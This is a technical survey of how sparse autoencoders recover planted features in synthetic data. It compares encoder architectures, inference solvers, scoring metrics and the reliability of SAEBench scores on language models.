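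Solving for the coefficients step by step avoids the problem. The method starts from the encoder's answer, in which the first two coefficients are 0.5 and the third is zero. Each step takes the dot product of each planted direction with the part of the vector not yet reconstructed, adds the result to that direction's coefficient, and replaces any negative coefficient with zero. The first two coefficients rise to 0.75, then 0.875, and approach the correct value of 1, while the third stays at zero.

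### What the proofs rule out

Researchers call the use of a one-pass encoder amortised inference, because training the encoder once replaces a separate calculation for every vector. The encoder's loss of accuracy compared with the best sparse code is the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

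O'Neill and colleagues prove that under superposition, an encoder with one linear map and a ReLU always leaves a gap between its output and the true sparse codes, even when those codes are recoverable in principle. Their proof generalises the triangle argument. If any two of $N$ features can fire together, exact recovery requires each latent's weights to give zero for every feature except its own. The table of the linear map's outputs for the $N$ single features must then be diagonal, with rank $N$. But the map's input has only $M$ dimensions, so the rank cannot exceed $M$, which is smaller than $N$.

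The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code, so a single failure is enough to create a gap. It does not give the size of the gap on typical data. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier work guarantees correct detection in most random vectors if the encoder starts close enough to the true dictionary. A TopK encoder might choose the right latents every time, but it would still get some strengths wrong because the activations it keeps are linear functions of the input.

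Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, prove a related limit for noisy data, which applies even to two features in two dimensions. If the two feature directions are neither orthogonal nor parallel, no function of a single projection of the input gives the exact probability that a feature is active. The best direction to project onto for feature 1 is $d_1$ plus a multiple of $d_2$ that changes with the input. The multiple is near zero when the input makes clear whether feature 2 is active, and negative when it doesn't. If both directions have length 3, their cosine is 0.8 and the noise has variance 1 in each dimension, the multiple goes as low as −0.95.

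### Freezing one part at a time

The experimenter can locate the error by combining two dictionaries with two ways of finding the coefficients:

| Dictionary | Coefficients | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, frozen | The SAE's own encoder | The starting score |
| Learned, frozen | Solved for each vector | Any gain is encoder error |
| Planted, frozen | A newly trained one-pass encoder | How well one pass can do with the right directions |
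| Planted, frozen | Solved for each vector | The ceiling set by the data and the solver |

FISTA, a common solver, is a faster version of the step-by-step procedure above with an L1 penalty. The penalty shrinks the coefficients, so the experimenter should refit the nonzero ones without it. All four rows need a similar L0 and should be compared on firing scores and correlations with the true strengths. Reconstruction is a poor measure here because a solver can improve it even when the dictionary's directions are wrong.

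If the second row is much better than the first, the learned directions are good and the encoder is using them poorly. If the second row is poor but the fourth is good, the error comes from the dictionary. The third row distinguishes errors caused by the limits of a one-pass encoder from those caused by training it together with the decoder.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, made most of this comparison and attributed the SAE's failure to its dictionary. Running FISTA on the SAE's learned directions did not close the gap, but running it on the planted directions recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale tested. Classical dictionary learning, which solves for each vector's coefficients throughout training, found better directions than SAEs in small problems but also failed when there were many features.

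One experiment tested the methods on new combinations of features. For example, features 1 and 2 fire together in training, as do features 2 and 3, but features 1 and 3 fire together only in the test. An encoder adapts to the combinations it was trained on, while a solver solves for each vector separately. An encoder's errors may therefore be small on familiar combinations and larger on new ones, so holding out some pairs when generating the data is a useful addition to the diagnostic.

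### Comparing encoders with compute counted

O'Neill and colleagues compared four methods on 16 planted features in eight dimensions, with exactly three active per vector. The first was a standard SAE, and the second was an SAE whose encoder is a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a network with at least one extra layer). The third was sparse coding, which solves for each vector's coefficients throughout training. The fourth was an SAE that uses a solver to find the coefficients only after training. They scored both coefficients and directions by MCC.

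- **True coefficients known.** They trained the two kinds of encoder directly on the correct answers. The widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the linear encoder.
- **True dictionary known.** MLPs scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the SAE, and the solver did best.
- **Neither known.** Sparse coding beat the other methods on coefficients by over 10 per cent. Sparse coding and MLPs both found better directions than the SAE, by about 10 per cent.

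The solver scored best when given the planted dictionary, but with learned directions it did no better than the ordinary SAE. This agrees with the diagnosis of Barin-Pacela and colleagues. However, the last test used only 1,024 training vectors, and half of the planted strengths were negative, which a ReLU encoder cannot output. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the scores.

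MLPs of every width overtook the SAE at about the same total compute. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, this happened at about $3 \times 10^{14}$ arithmetic operations, and the gap was slightly larger than in the small test. Sparse coding appeared to use about as much compute as an MLP, but this comparison is rough because the published formulas do not count its operations per vector in the same way. According to the solver's formulas, each step uses about as much compute as one complete SAE pass when the dictionary is large, so 50 steps use about as much as 50 passes.

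When O'Neill and colleagues made some features much more common than others, scores in the fully unsupervised test fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. Sparse coding still did best, but by a smaller margin.

### Sixteen settings, two kinds of failure

*Beyond SAEs*, from October 2026, shows that the diagnosis depends on the data. It tests 16 settings, combining four sizes of planted dictionary with four levels of inequality in firing rates. Features fire independently, with about 60 active per vector and strengths close to 1. Each SAE has one latent per feature and trains for five passes over a million vectors.

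The paper then freezes each trained decoder and runs 50 steps of FISTA per vector. These are the results when all features are equally common:

| SAE | Features | Cosine with planted directions | Coefficient correlation, encoder | Coefficient correlation, FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
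| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 3,072 features, both SAEs have nearly correct dictionaries, and most of the remaining error comes from the encoder. With 12,288 features, the TopK directions are barely closer to the planted ones than random directions are, and no solver can recover the strengths from them. So FISTA's success in the top rows is compatible with the failure that Barin-Pacela and colleagues report.

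Interference between features causes encoder errors even when the directions are good. By the formula in the section on generating data, 60 active features in 768 dimensions give the readings of inactive features a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the encoder uses the planted directions and a threshold that lets about 60 latents fire, a rough calculation suggests that it misses about 15 of the 60 active features and fires on about 15 inactive ones.

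Unequal firing rates damage the dictionary too. In the most unequal setting with 12,288 features, none of the six kinds of SAE tested had an average cosine above 0.36.

The paper's own method, ConSDL, removes the encoder. For each batch, it solves for the coefficients with FISTA, refits the nonzero ones without the sparsity penalty, and then updates the dictionary. An extra term pushes apart latents that fire together and point in very similar directions. In all 16 settings, the average cosine between learned and planted directions was between 0.92 and 1.00, and coefficient correlations were between 0.90 and 1.00.

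These results suggest that encoder errors during training help cause the dictionary errors seen afterwards, since wrong coefficients misdirect each decoder update. The synthetic tests do not isolate this effect, because ConSDL also adds refitting and the similarity term. On Pythia-160M, the solver without either addition left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead, and refitting revived them all. That may be why classical dictionary learning failed on large problems in the earlier study.

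At the most unequal firing rates, ConSDL also activated 103 to 128 latents per vector, about twice the true L0, so its precision there may be much lower than the correlations suggest. The synthetic data contain no correlated or hierarchical features. The SAEs might have done better with longer training, since they were trained on 5 million vectors, including repeats, while the recommended SynthSAEBench run uses 200 million. On Pythia-160M with 12,288 latents, ConSDL took about 11 times as long per token to train as a ReLU SAE and 59 times as long to compute activations.

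### Natural-gradient inference on SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench includes correlated and hierarchical features, and Vafaii and colleagues used it to test BeFOND, another method without an encoder. BeFOND gives each latent a probability of being active and updates all the probabilities together over several steps. A latent that already accounts for part of the vector lowers the evidence for latents that overlap with it, an effect called explaining away. For example, rain or a sprinkler could explain wet grass, but if the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely.

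BeFOND also trains the dictionary with natural gradient descent. Under ordinary gradient descent, a latent that fires rarely receives small average updates. With SynthSAEBench's firing rates, the slowest part of the dictionary would take at least 800 times as long to learn as the fastest. Natural gradient descent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities, which under idealised conditions makes all directions learn at the same speed.

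In the full-width test, every method had 16,384 latents for the 16,384 planted features. BeFOND had the highest MCC and F1, both overall and for the rarest quarter of features. The one-pass SAEs thus scored lower even with enough latents for every feature.

A second test kept 4,096 latents and reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which raised the average largest overlap from roughly 0.11 to 0.27. BeFOND had the highest MCC throughout, with no dead latents, and its lead grew as the overlap increased. When Vafaii and colleagues removed the interactions between latents, recovery fell more at high overlap than at low overlap. Restoring only the interactions that suppress other latents reversed much of the loss.

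BeFOND's latents are either on or off, which suits this benchmark because a feature's strength usually varies little from one firing to the next. Neither MCC on directions nor F1 penalises a method for ignoring that variation. The generator's scaling of child features by their parents was also turned off, which reduced the variation further. Repeating the test with widely varying strengths would show how much BeFOND benefits from this match. BeFOND was trained on about as many vectors as the SAEs, but took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

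### The case against stronger inference

A solver can fit the noise that superposition creates by using small overlaps between a vector and the wrong directions to improve the reconstruction. In the TopK results in *Beyond SAEs*, for example, FISTA raised explained variance from 0.40 to 0.42 with 12,288 equally common features, while the correlation with the true strengths stayed at 0.02. Matching Pursuit SAEs can overfit in the same way during training.

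Another objection, which Bricken and colleagues raised against the classical algorithms, is that a language model may be unable to use what a solver finds. O'Neill and colleagues responded with a test on GPT-2. A language model wrote explanations of the latents, and these predicted the firings of MLP latents (median F1 of 0.83) better than those of SAE latents (about 0.6). But a latent can be easy to explain without being a feature that GPT-2 uses, and the iterative method they tested scored no better than the SAE.

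How well a one-pass encoder recovers the features also depends on the planted directions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa et al., 2026) trained the directions together with a linear TopK encoder, using the true features as targets. The encoder then recovered the features well wherever sparse recovery is theoretically possible. A language model may likewise arrange its features so that its next layer can read them in one pass. If so, nearly all the tests above would overstate the encoder's errors, because they use random directions.

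To check whether a solver is fitting noise, the experimenter can run it at the same L0 on a random dictionary of the same size. Any variance it explains in that run comes from the flexibility of the inference, since the dictionary has no correct directions. Only gains in firing scores and coefficient correlations show that the solver is finding the planted features.

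## Comparing architectures

Two studies from 2026 rank SAE architectures by how well they recover planted features. Matryoshka SAEs do very badly in one and best in the other. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Anton Korznikov and colleagues, plants 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlation and hierarchy. The studies also differ in their SAEs, scores and training, and a rerun on shared data shows that the data alone don't explain the disagreement.

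### TopK ahead on independent features

Korznikov and colleagues gave every SAE the correct width (3,200) and the correct L0 (20). These are the shares of planted features that had a latent with a cosine above 0.8:

| SAE | Equal firing rates | Long-tailed firing rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

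Explained variance did not reflect these differences. When feature frequencies were long-tailed, the SAEs mainly found the most frequent features. The Matryoshka SAE found a few more features of middling frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

Korznikov and colleagues credit TopK's success to its hard limit of exactly 20 latents per vector, which leaves training less room to find other solutions. Consistent with this, the number of active latents can vary from vector to vector in all three SAEs that failed. But the study does not test this explanation, and the result is surprising because the number of planted features per vector also varies, which should favour BatchTopK.

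The section on sparsity recommended BatchTopK for such data, based on tests with at most 50 features and little or no overlap. That advice evidently doesn't apply to very crowded data, where an experimenter should try both TopK and BatchTopK. To find out why BatchTopK fails, one could start a BatchTopK SAE from the weights of the successful TopK SAE. If the weights stay there during training, the random starting point was the problem, but if they move away, the BatchTopK training objective favours some other dictionary.

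### Matryoshka ahead on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs, but not plain TopK. Each SAE had 4,096 latents and was trained on 200 million vectors. They used seven L0 levels from 15 to 45, with five seeds at each.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, with a peak of about 0.88, and the best MCC, although they reconstructed the data poorly. Their scores dropped at low L0, apparently because many latents died. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best but recovered the planted features poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs had almost the same F1 at L0 values of 20 and 25. For most SAEs, the spread between seeds was too small to see on the plots, so chance does not explain the order.

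No SAE came close to the supervised classifiers, which had a mean F1 of 0.974 (mean precision 0.98, mean recall 0.97). Those classifiers are linear and use the same vectors as the SAEs, so overlap between the planted features can't account for most of the gap.

### Changing one property of the benchmark

To vary superposition, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 and kept L0 at 25. As the features became more crowded, explained variance fell for every architecture except Matching Pursuit, for which it rose while MCC and F1 fell. They concluded that Matching Pursuit SAEs use the accidental overlaps between features to improve reconstruction.

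Matching pursuit can reconstruct part of a vector through accidental overlap alone. At each step, it picks the direction closest to what is left of the vector and removes that part. With 4,096 random directions and an unrelated vector, a rough calculation suggests that 25 steps account for about a sixth of the vector's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, a third in 768 and two thirds in 256. A one-pass encoder has less opportunity to exploit such overlaps because it chooses all its latents at once and cannot adapt each choice to what the others left over.

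Another ablation gave all features the same spread in firing strength and raised that spread from 0.5 to 10. F1 and explained variance dropped for every SAE at high spreads, because weak firings are hard to tell from interference. MCC rose, and L1 SAEs had the highest MCC, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain.

At a spread of 10, the generator's ReLU sets about a third of firings to zero, and a parent with zero strength also sets its children to zero. The true L0 therefore falls by more than a third, but the SAEs still had an L0 of 25. The L1 SAEs may just have been harmed least by an L0 that was too high. Repeating the test with L0 adjusted to the new data would show whether this is the case.

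The other changes had less effect on the order:

- **Correlation strength.** Stronger correlation raised explained variance for all SAEs except Matryoshka, which had more dead latents. F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no clear trend.
- **Correlation rank.** Using between 1 and 100 shared influences made almost no difference.
- **Firing rates.** When they lowered all the rates, and the SAEs' L0 in proportion, Matryoshka still led on recovery and Matching Pursuit on reconstruction.
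- **Depth.** With two children per parent and six levels below the root, the order was again the same, and L1 SAEs did badly on every score.

The deeper trees contain 16,256 of the 16,384 features, compared with 10,880 in the standard version. None of these variants removes the hierarchy, so they cannot show whether Matryoshka SAEs need it to outperform the other architectures. The sizes of their nested groups may also have helped. The groups contained 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the first three sizes equal the numbers of roots, children and grandchildren in the benchmark's trees. Nobody could choose the sizes so well for a language model, and a fair test would include trees that do not match them.

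### The same data with a different winner

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, with the hyperparameters from their own test:

| SAE | Explained variance, $k = 20$ | MMCS, $k = 20$ | Explained variance, $k = 100$ | MMCS, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
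| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

TopK again ranks first. Matryoshka ranks last, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it best on the same data. Hierarchy is evidently not enough for a Matryoshka SAE to perform best.

The different scores do not explain the reversal either. If the SAEs still had 3,200 latents, this MMCS must be an average over latents, because so few latents could not bring an average over all 16,384 planted features near 0.83. For any one dictionary, an average over latents without one-to-one matching should be at least as high as the MCC. Yet the best Matryoshka SAE of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had an MCC of 0.78, twice the values in this table. Neither value of $k$ fits the data well, but 20 is only a little below the suitable level of about 25, which is not far enough off to explain such a large gap. The other value, 100, is about three times the true L0.

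The most likely explanation is therefore the training recipe. Korznikov and colleagues used the same settings for every architecture. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned the starting threshold of their JumpReLU SAEs, phased in the L1 penalty and designed a new auxiliary loss for Matryoshka SAEs. The usual auxiliary loss trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the full SAE has missed, but the first group of 128 latents misses much more on its own. The new loss trains the dead latents in each group to reconstruct that group's error. It left fewer dead latents and improved recovery, especially at low L0.

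A follow-up shows how much the recipe can change. In *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* (2026), Chanin describes having Claude, Anthropic's AI model, propose and run experiments on SynthSAEBench in a loop. Starting from the Matryoshka SAE, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the supervised classifiers, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Three of the changes were:

- starting with a higher L0 and lowering it steadily to the target;
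- stopping the losses of the larger inner groups from changing the latents of smaller groups, while keeping the influence of the full SAE's loss;
- refining the encoder's output over a few steps, an idea from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning.

Using more than three refinement steps increased explained variance but made recovery worse, much as in Matching Pursuit SAEs. A commenter reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different refinement, which switches off any active latent whose removal would hardly affect the reconstruction. This is higher than the supervised classifiers' F1, so 0.974 was not the upper limit.

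Gains like these may be specific to the benchmark. Chanin suspected that Claude had optimised too much for this one generator, and attempts to confirm the improvements on language models were inconclusive. Another commenter warned that automated searches involve so many attempts that some will score well by luck.

### A rule of thumb for difficulty

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse list of numbers from a shorter vector, offers a way to compare how hard the two data sets are. With $k$ active features out of $N$, the number of dimensions $D$ should satisfy

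$$D \ge C\,k\ln(N/k),$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the size of the problem.

The formula comes from counting the ways to choose $k$ features out of $N$. There are roughly $(eN/k)^k$, and the logarithm of that number is $k\ln(N/k) + k$. The vector must contain enough information to identify one of these combinations, and each dimension can hold only a limited amount. Liu and colleagues and Barin-Pacela and colleagues both cite the formal result that random directions nearly preserve the distances between sparse codes if $D$ is large enough by this formula. Two different codes with $k$ active features then cannot produce the same vector.

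Here are the values for five of the tests described so far:

| Test | $k$ | $N$ | $D$ | $k\ln(N/k)$ | $D$ divided by $k\ln(N/k)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, first test | 5 | 512 | 256 | 23 | 11 |
| SynthSAEBench | 34 | 16,384 | 768 | 210 | 3.7 |
| *Beyond SAEs*, largest dictionary | 60 | 12,288 | 768 | 319 | 2.4 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, small test | 10 | 100 | 47 | 23 | 2.0 |
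| *Sanity Checks* | 20 | 3,200 | 100 | 101 | 1.0 |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured the constant by giving a solver the planted directions and varying the number of dimensions. The solver recovered the coefficients nearly perfectly once $C$ reached about 2. At that value, the *Sanity Checks* data would need about 200 dimensions but have 100, while SynthSAEBench would need 420 and has 768.

The number of features per dimension, which Korznikov and colleagues used in *Sanity Checks* to argue that earlier tests were too easy, is a poor guide to this difficulty. It is 32 in *Sanity Checks* and 21 in SynthSAEBench, which is not a large difference. The number of active features matters much more, because the total number of features, $N$, appears only inside the logarithm. *Sanity Checks* has one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench.

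#### Where the rule stops working

The rule applies to finding the coefficients when the directions are known, but training can learn the directions even when the coefficients cannot be recovered. In *Sanity Checks*, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions with about half the dimensions the rule requires. This is possible because training combines evidence from many vectors, so errors in individual coefficients can average out.

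The activations of that TopK SAE were probably much worse than its directions. A rough calculation suggests that if its encoder used the planted directions and kept the 20 largest activations, only about seven would belong to active features. Korznikov and colleagues did not report firing scores, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a milder gap of the same kind. With 100 planted features, their TopK SAE had an average cosine of 0.93 with the planted directions but a precision of only 0.49.

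The rule also does not account for how often each feature fires. Both versions of the *Sanity Checks* data have the same $k$, $N$ and $D$, but TopK's recovery fell from 99.9 to 43 per cent when the firing rates were unequal. The added difficulty comes from learning directions that seldom appear. Finding the coefficients should be easier with unequal rates, because some combinations are much more likely than others, and including these probabilities lowers the figure of 101 to about 77.

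Having enough dimensions does not ensure success either. Liu and colleagues point out that the theory guarantees the information is present but gives no practical way to extract it. Their TopK SAEs came close to the best achievable result once $D$ exceeded $k\ln(N/k)$. In *Beyond SAEs*, by contrast, TopK failed at 2.4 times that value, and with equal firing rates the ReLU SAE matched or beat TopK at every dictionary size. So TopK's lead in *Sanity Checks* is not a general result.

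### Other differences between the studies

The two studies count missing features differently. Korznikov and colleagues divide by all 3,200 planted features, so each one an SAE misses lowers its score. MCC and F1 on SynthSAEBench do not penalise an SAE for having fewer latents than there are planted features.

Recovery scores in the long-tailed *Sanity Checks* experiment could be much higher if only the most frequent quarter of the features were counted. The three weaker SAEs recovered about 220 to 290 features, or 7 to 9 per cent of the total. If these were all among the 800 most frequent, the SAEs would score 28 to 36 per cent on that quarter. TopK recovered nearly 1,400 features, or 43 per cent of the total, so its score on that quarter could be close to 100 per cent.

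The two datasets also differ in how many training examples they provide of their rarest features. In the recommended SynthSAEBench run, even the rarest features outside the trees fire about 100,000 times. The same number of vectors from the long-tailed *Sanity Checks* data would contain fewer than 700 examples of the rarest feature.

A shortage of examples can also remove the differences between architectures. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues increased the number of planted features from 100 to 5,000, TopK lost its advantage and every method's average cosine was between about 0.2 and 0.35. These runs used 5,000 training vectors with ten active features each, so each planted feature fired only about ten times, compared with 500 times when there were 100 features. The test is therefore weak evidence about which architecture would be better with enough data.

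### Are the tests too hard?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the imperfect recovery to the SAEs themselves, because data that exactly follow the linear model should be the best possible conditions for them. The opposing view is that such tests are nearly impossible to pass, because there are too few dimensions or the SAE has too few latents.

In the follow-up, an SAE with the same number of latents (4,096) reached an F1 of 0.97 on SynthSAEBench after changes to its architecture and training. The original 0.88 was therefore not a limit set by the data or the width, which supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso on F1.

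Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true activations, in effect giving it a perfect encoder. Its MCC was about 0.87, probably because a decoder this narrow still mixes correlated features (feature hedging). This ceiling accounts for about 0.13 of the original Matryoshka SAE's 0.22 shortfall from a perfect MCC. The improved SAE is within 0.03 of the ceiling, so most of its remaining error in direction comes from the narrow width and the reconstruction loss, which are not the best possible conditions for an SAE.

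When features fire at equal rates in *Sanity Checks*, there are too few dimensions to expect accurate activations, but TopK shows that an SAE can still learn the directions. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did not find this solution. When the rates are unequal, some of the missing features may have had too few training examples. Plotting recovery against the number of examples per feature would show how many were missed for this reason.

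A more realistic test need not be harder, although Korznikov and colleagues argue that it must be, because three of the four SAEs fail on independent features. Correlation and hierarchy do make recovery harder, but language models also have many more dimensions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million features with 100 active at once, for which $k\ln(N/k)$ is about 920. A typical model has about 4,096 dimensions, which is 4.4 times as many. That ratio is close to the one in SynthSAEBench and far above the one in *Sanity Checks*. The example is not evidence about real models, since nobody knows how many features they have or how many are active, but it shows that a realistic number of features need not make the problem as crowded as it is with 100 dimensions.

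Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They attribute TopK's lead to the simplicity of the synthetic data, because TopK did not stand out in their tests on a language model.

### Rules for a fair comparison

1. **Train every architecture on the same data at the same width.** Include plain TopK and BatchTopK, since the two studies leave open which is better on hierarchical data with a good recipe for both.
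2. **Match L0 and measure it.** Compare the SAEs at several levels around the true L0, and check the final level on new data. The poor recovery of Plascencia's L1 SAEs, which had far too many active latents, says nothing about L1 SAEs at the right L0.
3. **Give each architecture the same tuning budget.** Default settings favour whichever architecture they happen to suit. Report results with both the default and the tuned recipe, so that readers can see how much of the gap comes from tuning.
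4. **Tune on some generators and score on others.** The final generators should have new directions, firing rates and trees. An improvement that disappears on them was specific to the tuning data.
5. **Vary the difficulty deliberately.** With SynthSAEBench's features, 256, 768 and 1,536 dimensions give ratios of 1.2, 3.7 and 7.3. Adding plain TopK at 256 dimensions would connect the benchmark to the conditions in *Sanity Checks*. Repeat the comparison without hierarchy, with equal firing rates and with a wide spread of strengths.
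6. **Use the same scores throughout.** Report the share of planted features recovered, MCC and F1 for every SAE, because an architecture can lead on directions and trail on firings.
7. **Show what was achievable.** Train a decoder of the same width on the true activations to find the highest realistic MCC, and train supervised classifiers as a reference point for F1.
8. **Report the order for each generator separately.** An average over generators would hide a case like that of the L1 SAEs, which had the best MCC when strengths varied widely and did badly on every score with deep trees.

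## Checking real-model metrics against planted truth

Researchers who compare SAEs on language models cannot compute MCC or F1, so they rely on indirect scores, many of them from SAEBench, a standard suite of tests. They can check these scores on planted data, since a good indirect score should rank SAEs trained on that data in roughly the same order as MCC and F1 do. Chanin ran this check in May 2026 on the 35 SynthSAEBench SAEs described in the section on scoring.

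### Three indirect scores

Sparse probing starts with a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a text is in French. The experimenter picks the $k$ latents most informative about that concept, trains a simple classifier on those latents alone, and reports its accuracy on new data.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. The classifier learns a target concept, such as profession, from examples in which a second concept, such as gender, always agrees with it. The experimenter then sets the $N$ latents most associated with the second concept to zero and measures how much of the gap to an unbiased classifier this closes.

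Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a group of related classes, such as four professions, with one classifier for each. The experimenter removes the $N$ latents that matter most for one classifier. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop for the others.

Chanin built planted versions of all three metrics. The 92 probing tasks involve detecting whether a feature, or a logical combination of two or three features, is firing. TPP uses 60 groups of four sibling features, and SCR uses 9 to 12 pairs of features from different trees. Some probing and TPP tasks are negative controls, based on features too rare for an SAE with 4,096 latents to have learned, so a good metric's scores on them should not correlate with SAE quality.

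### How well they track recovery

An indirect score passed if its ranking of the trained SAEs agreed with either true score. These are some of the rank correlations:

| Score | With MCC | With F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, $k = 1$ | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, $k = 16$ | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations, $k = 16$ | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| Sparse probing, control features, $k = 16$ | +0.19 | −0.37 |
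| TPP, $N = 10$ | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, $N = 500$ | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| TPP, control features, $N = 500$ | +0.71 | +0.25 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, $N = 500$ | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Only sparse probing passes, and it mainly tracks MCC. It tracks F1 less well because the classifier sets its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that often fires weakly at the wrong time barely lowers accuracy. Accuracy also saturates. At $k = 16$, it was above 0.99 on single features for almost every SAE, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The correlations pool all seven L0 levels, and both accuracy and MCC may rise with L0, so the calculation would be worth repeating among SAEs with the same L0.

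TPP does not correlate with MCC at $N = 10$, the usual setting. It does at $N = 500$, but the correlation is even stronger for features the SAE should not have learned.

At $N = 10$, SCR scored the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although the metric looks acceptable when only the trained SAEs are compared. This is probably because the oracle needs only one latent for the unwanted feature, so the other nine deletions remove something else. At $N = 500$, the test deletes an eighth of the dictionary, probably including the oracle's only latent for the target. An SAE that spreads the target over many latents would lose less.

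Chanin also changed the generator's firing rates and the spread of its strengths, and trained five SAEs on each of three variants. SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, which Chanin treats as a serious failure. But sparse probing's correlation ranged from 0 to +1.00 in the same test, and a random ordering of five SAEs would reach +0.90 or more about one time in 24. The oracle result is much better evidence against SCR.

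A different weakness appeared when Chanin took a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B and either shuffled its decoder or replaced it with random weights at the same L0. This test included two scores that cannot be checked on planted data because they need real text or a real model. The first is automated interpretation, in which one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when it fires. The second is RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents changes one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others.

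| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing tracked MCC on planted data, even though it doesn't use the decoder and MCC depends only on the decoder. This is possible only because good encoders and good decoders usually occur together. TPP and SCR do detect a broken decoder, but they rank working SAEs poorly. On Gemma, both scores at $N = 500$ even fell as training continued.

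Chanin advises against TPP and SCR, and recommends reconstruction measures, sparse probing (preferably a version with 113 data sets), automated interpretation and RAVEL's main score. The last two recommendations are based on low noise and steady improvement during training, not on any comparison with planted features.

### Frozen weights on Gemma and Llama

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests how well an SAE scores on real models when it is not allowed to learn properly. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. One version kept its random decoder directions throughout training, and another kept its random encoder directions. In the third, the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

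The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). The probing and editing figures come from different baselines, as the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, $k = 1$ | Probing, $k = 5$ | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
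| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every metric. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests over three seeds, comparing trained SAEs with each baseline under two ways of drawing the random directions. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The tests found no clear difference in the other 19 comparisons, but three seeds are too few to conclude that the baselines match the trained SAEs. Still, the gaps are small enough that a good score on its own is unconvincing.

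The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction $r$ is almost perpendicular to any given feature $d$. The direction

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,d$$

satisfies the constraint, yet has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The best match among all 73,728 random starting directions would be only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of being able to match a given feature exactly, which is true but leaves room for a great deal of learning. The fully frozen decoder has no such freedom, and it did much worse at reconstruction. Its respectable probing score is no surprise, since probing ignores the decoder and its encoder was free to learn.

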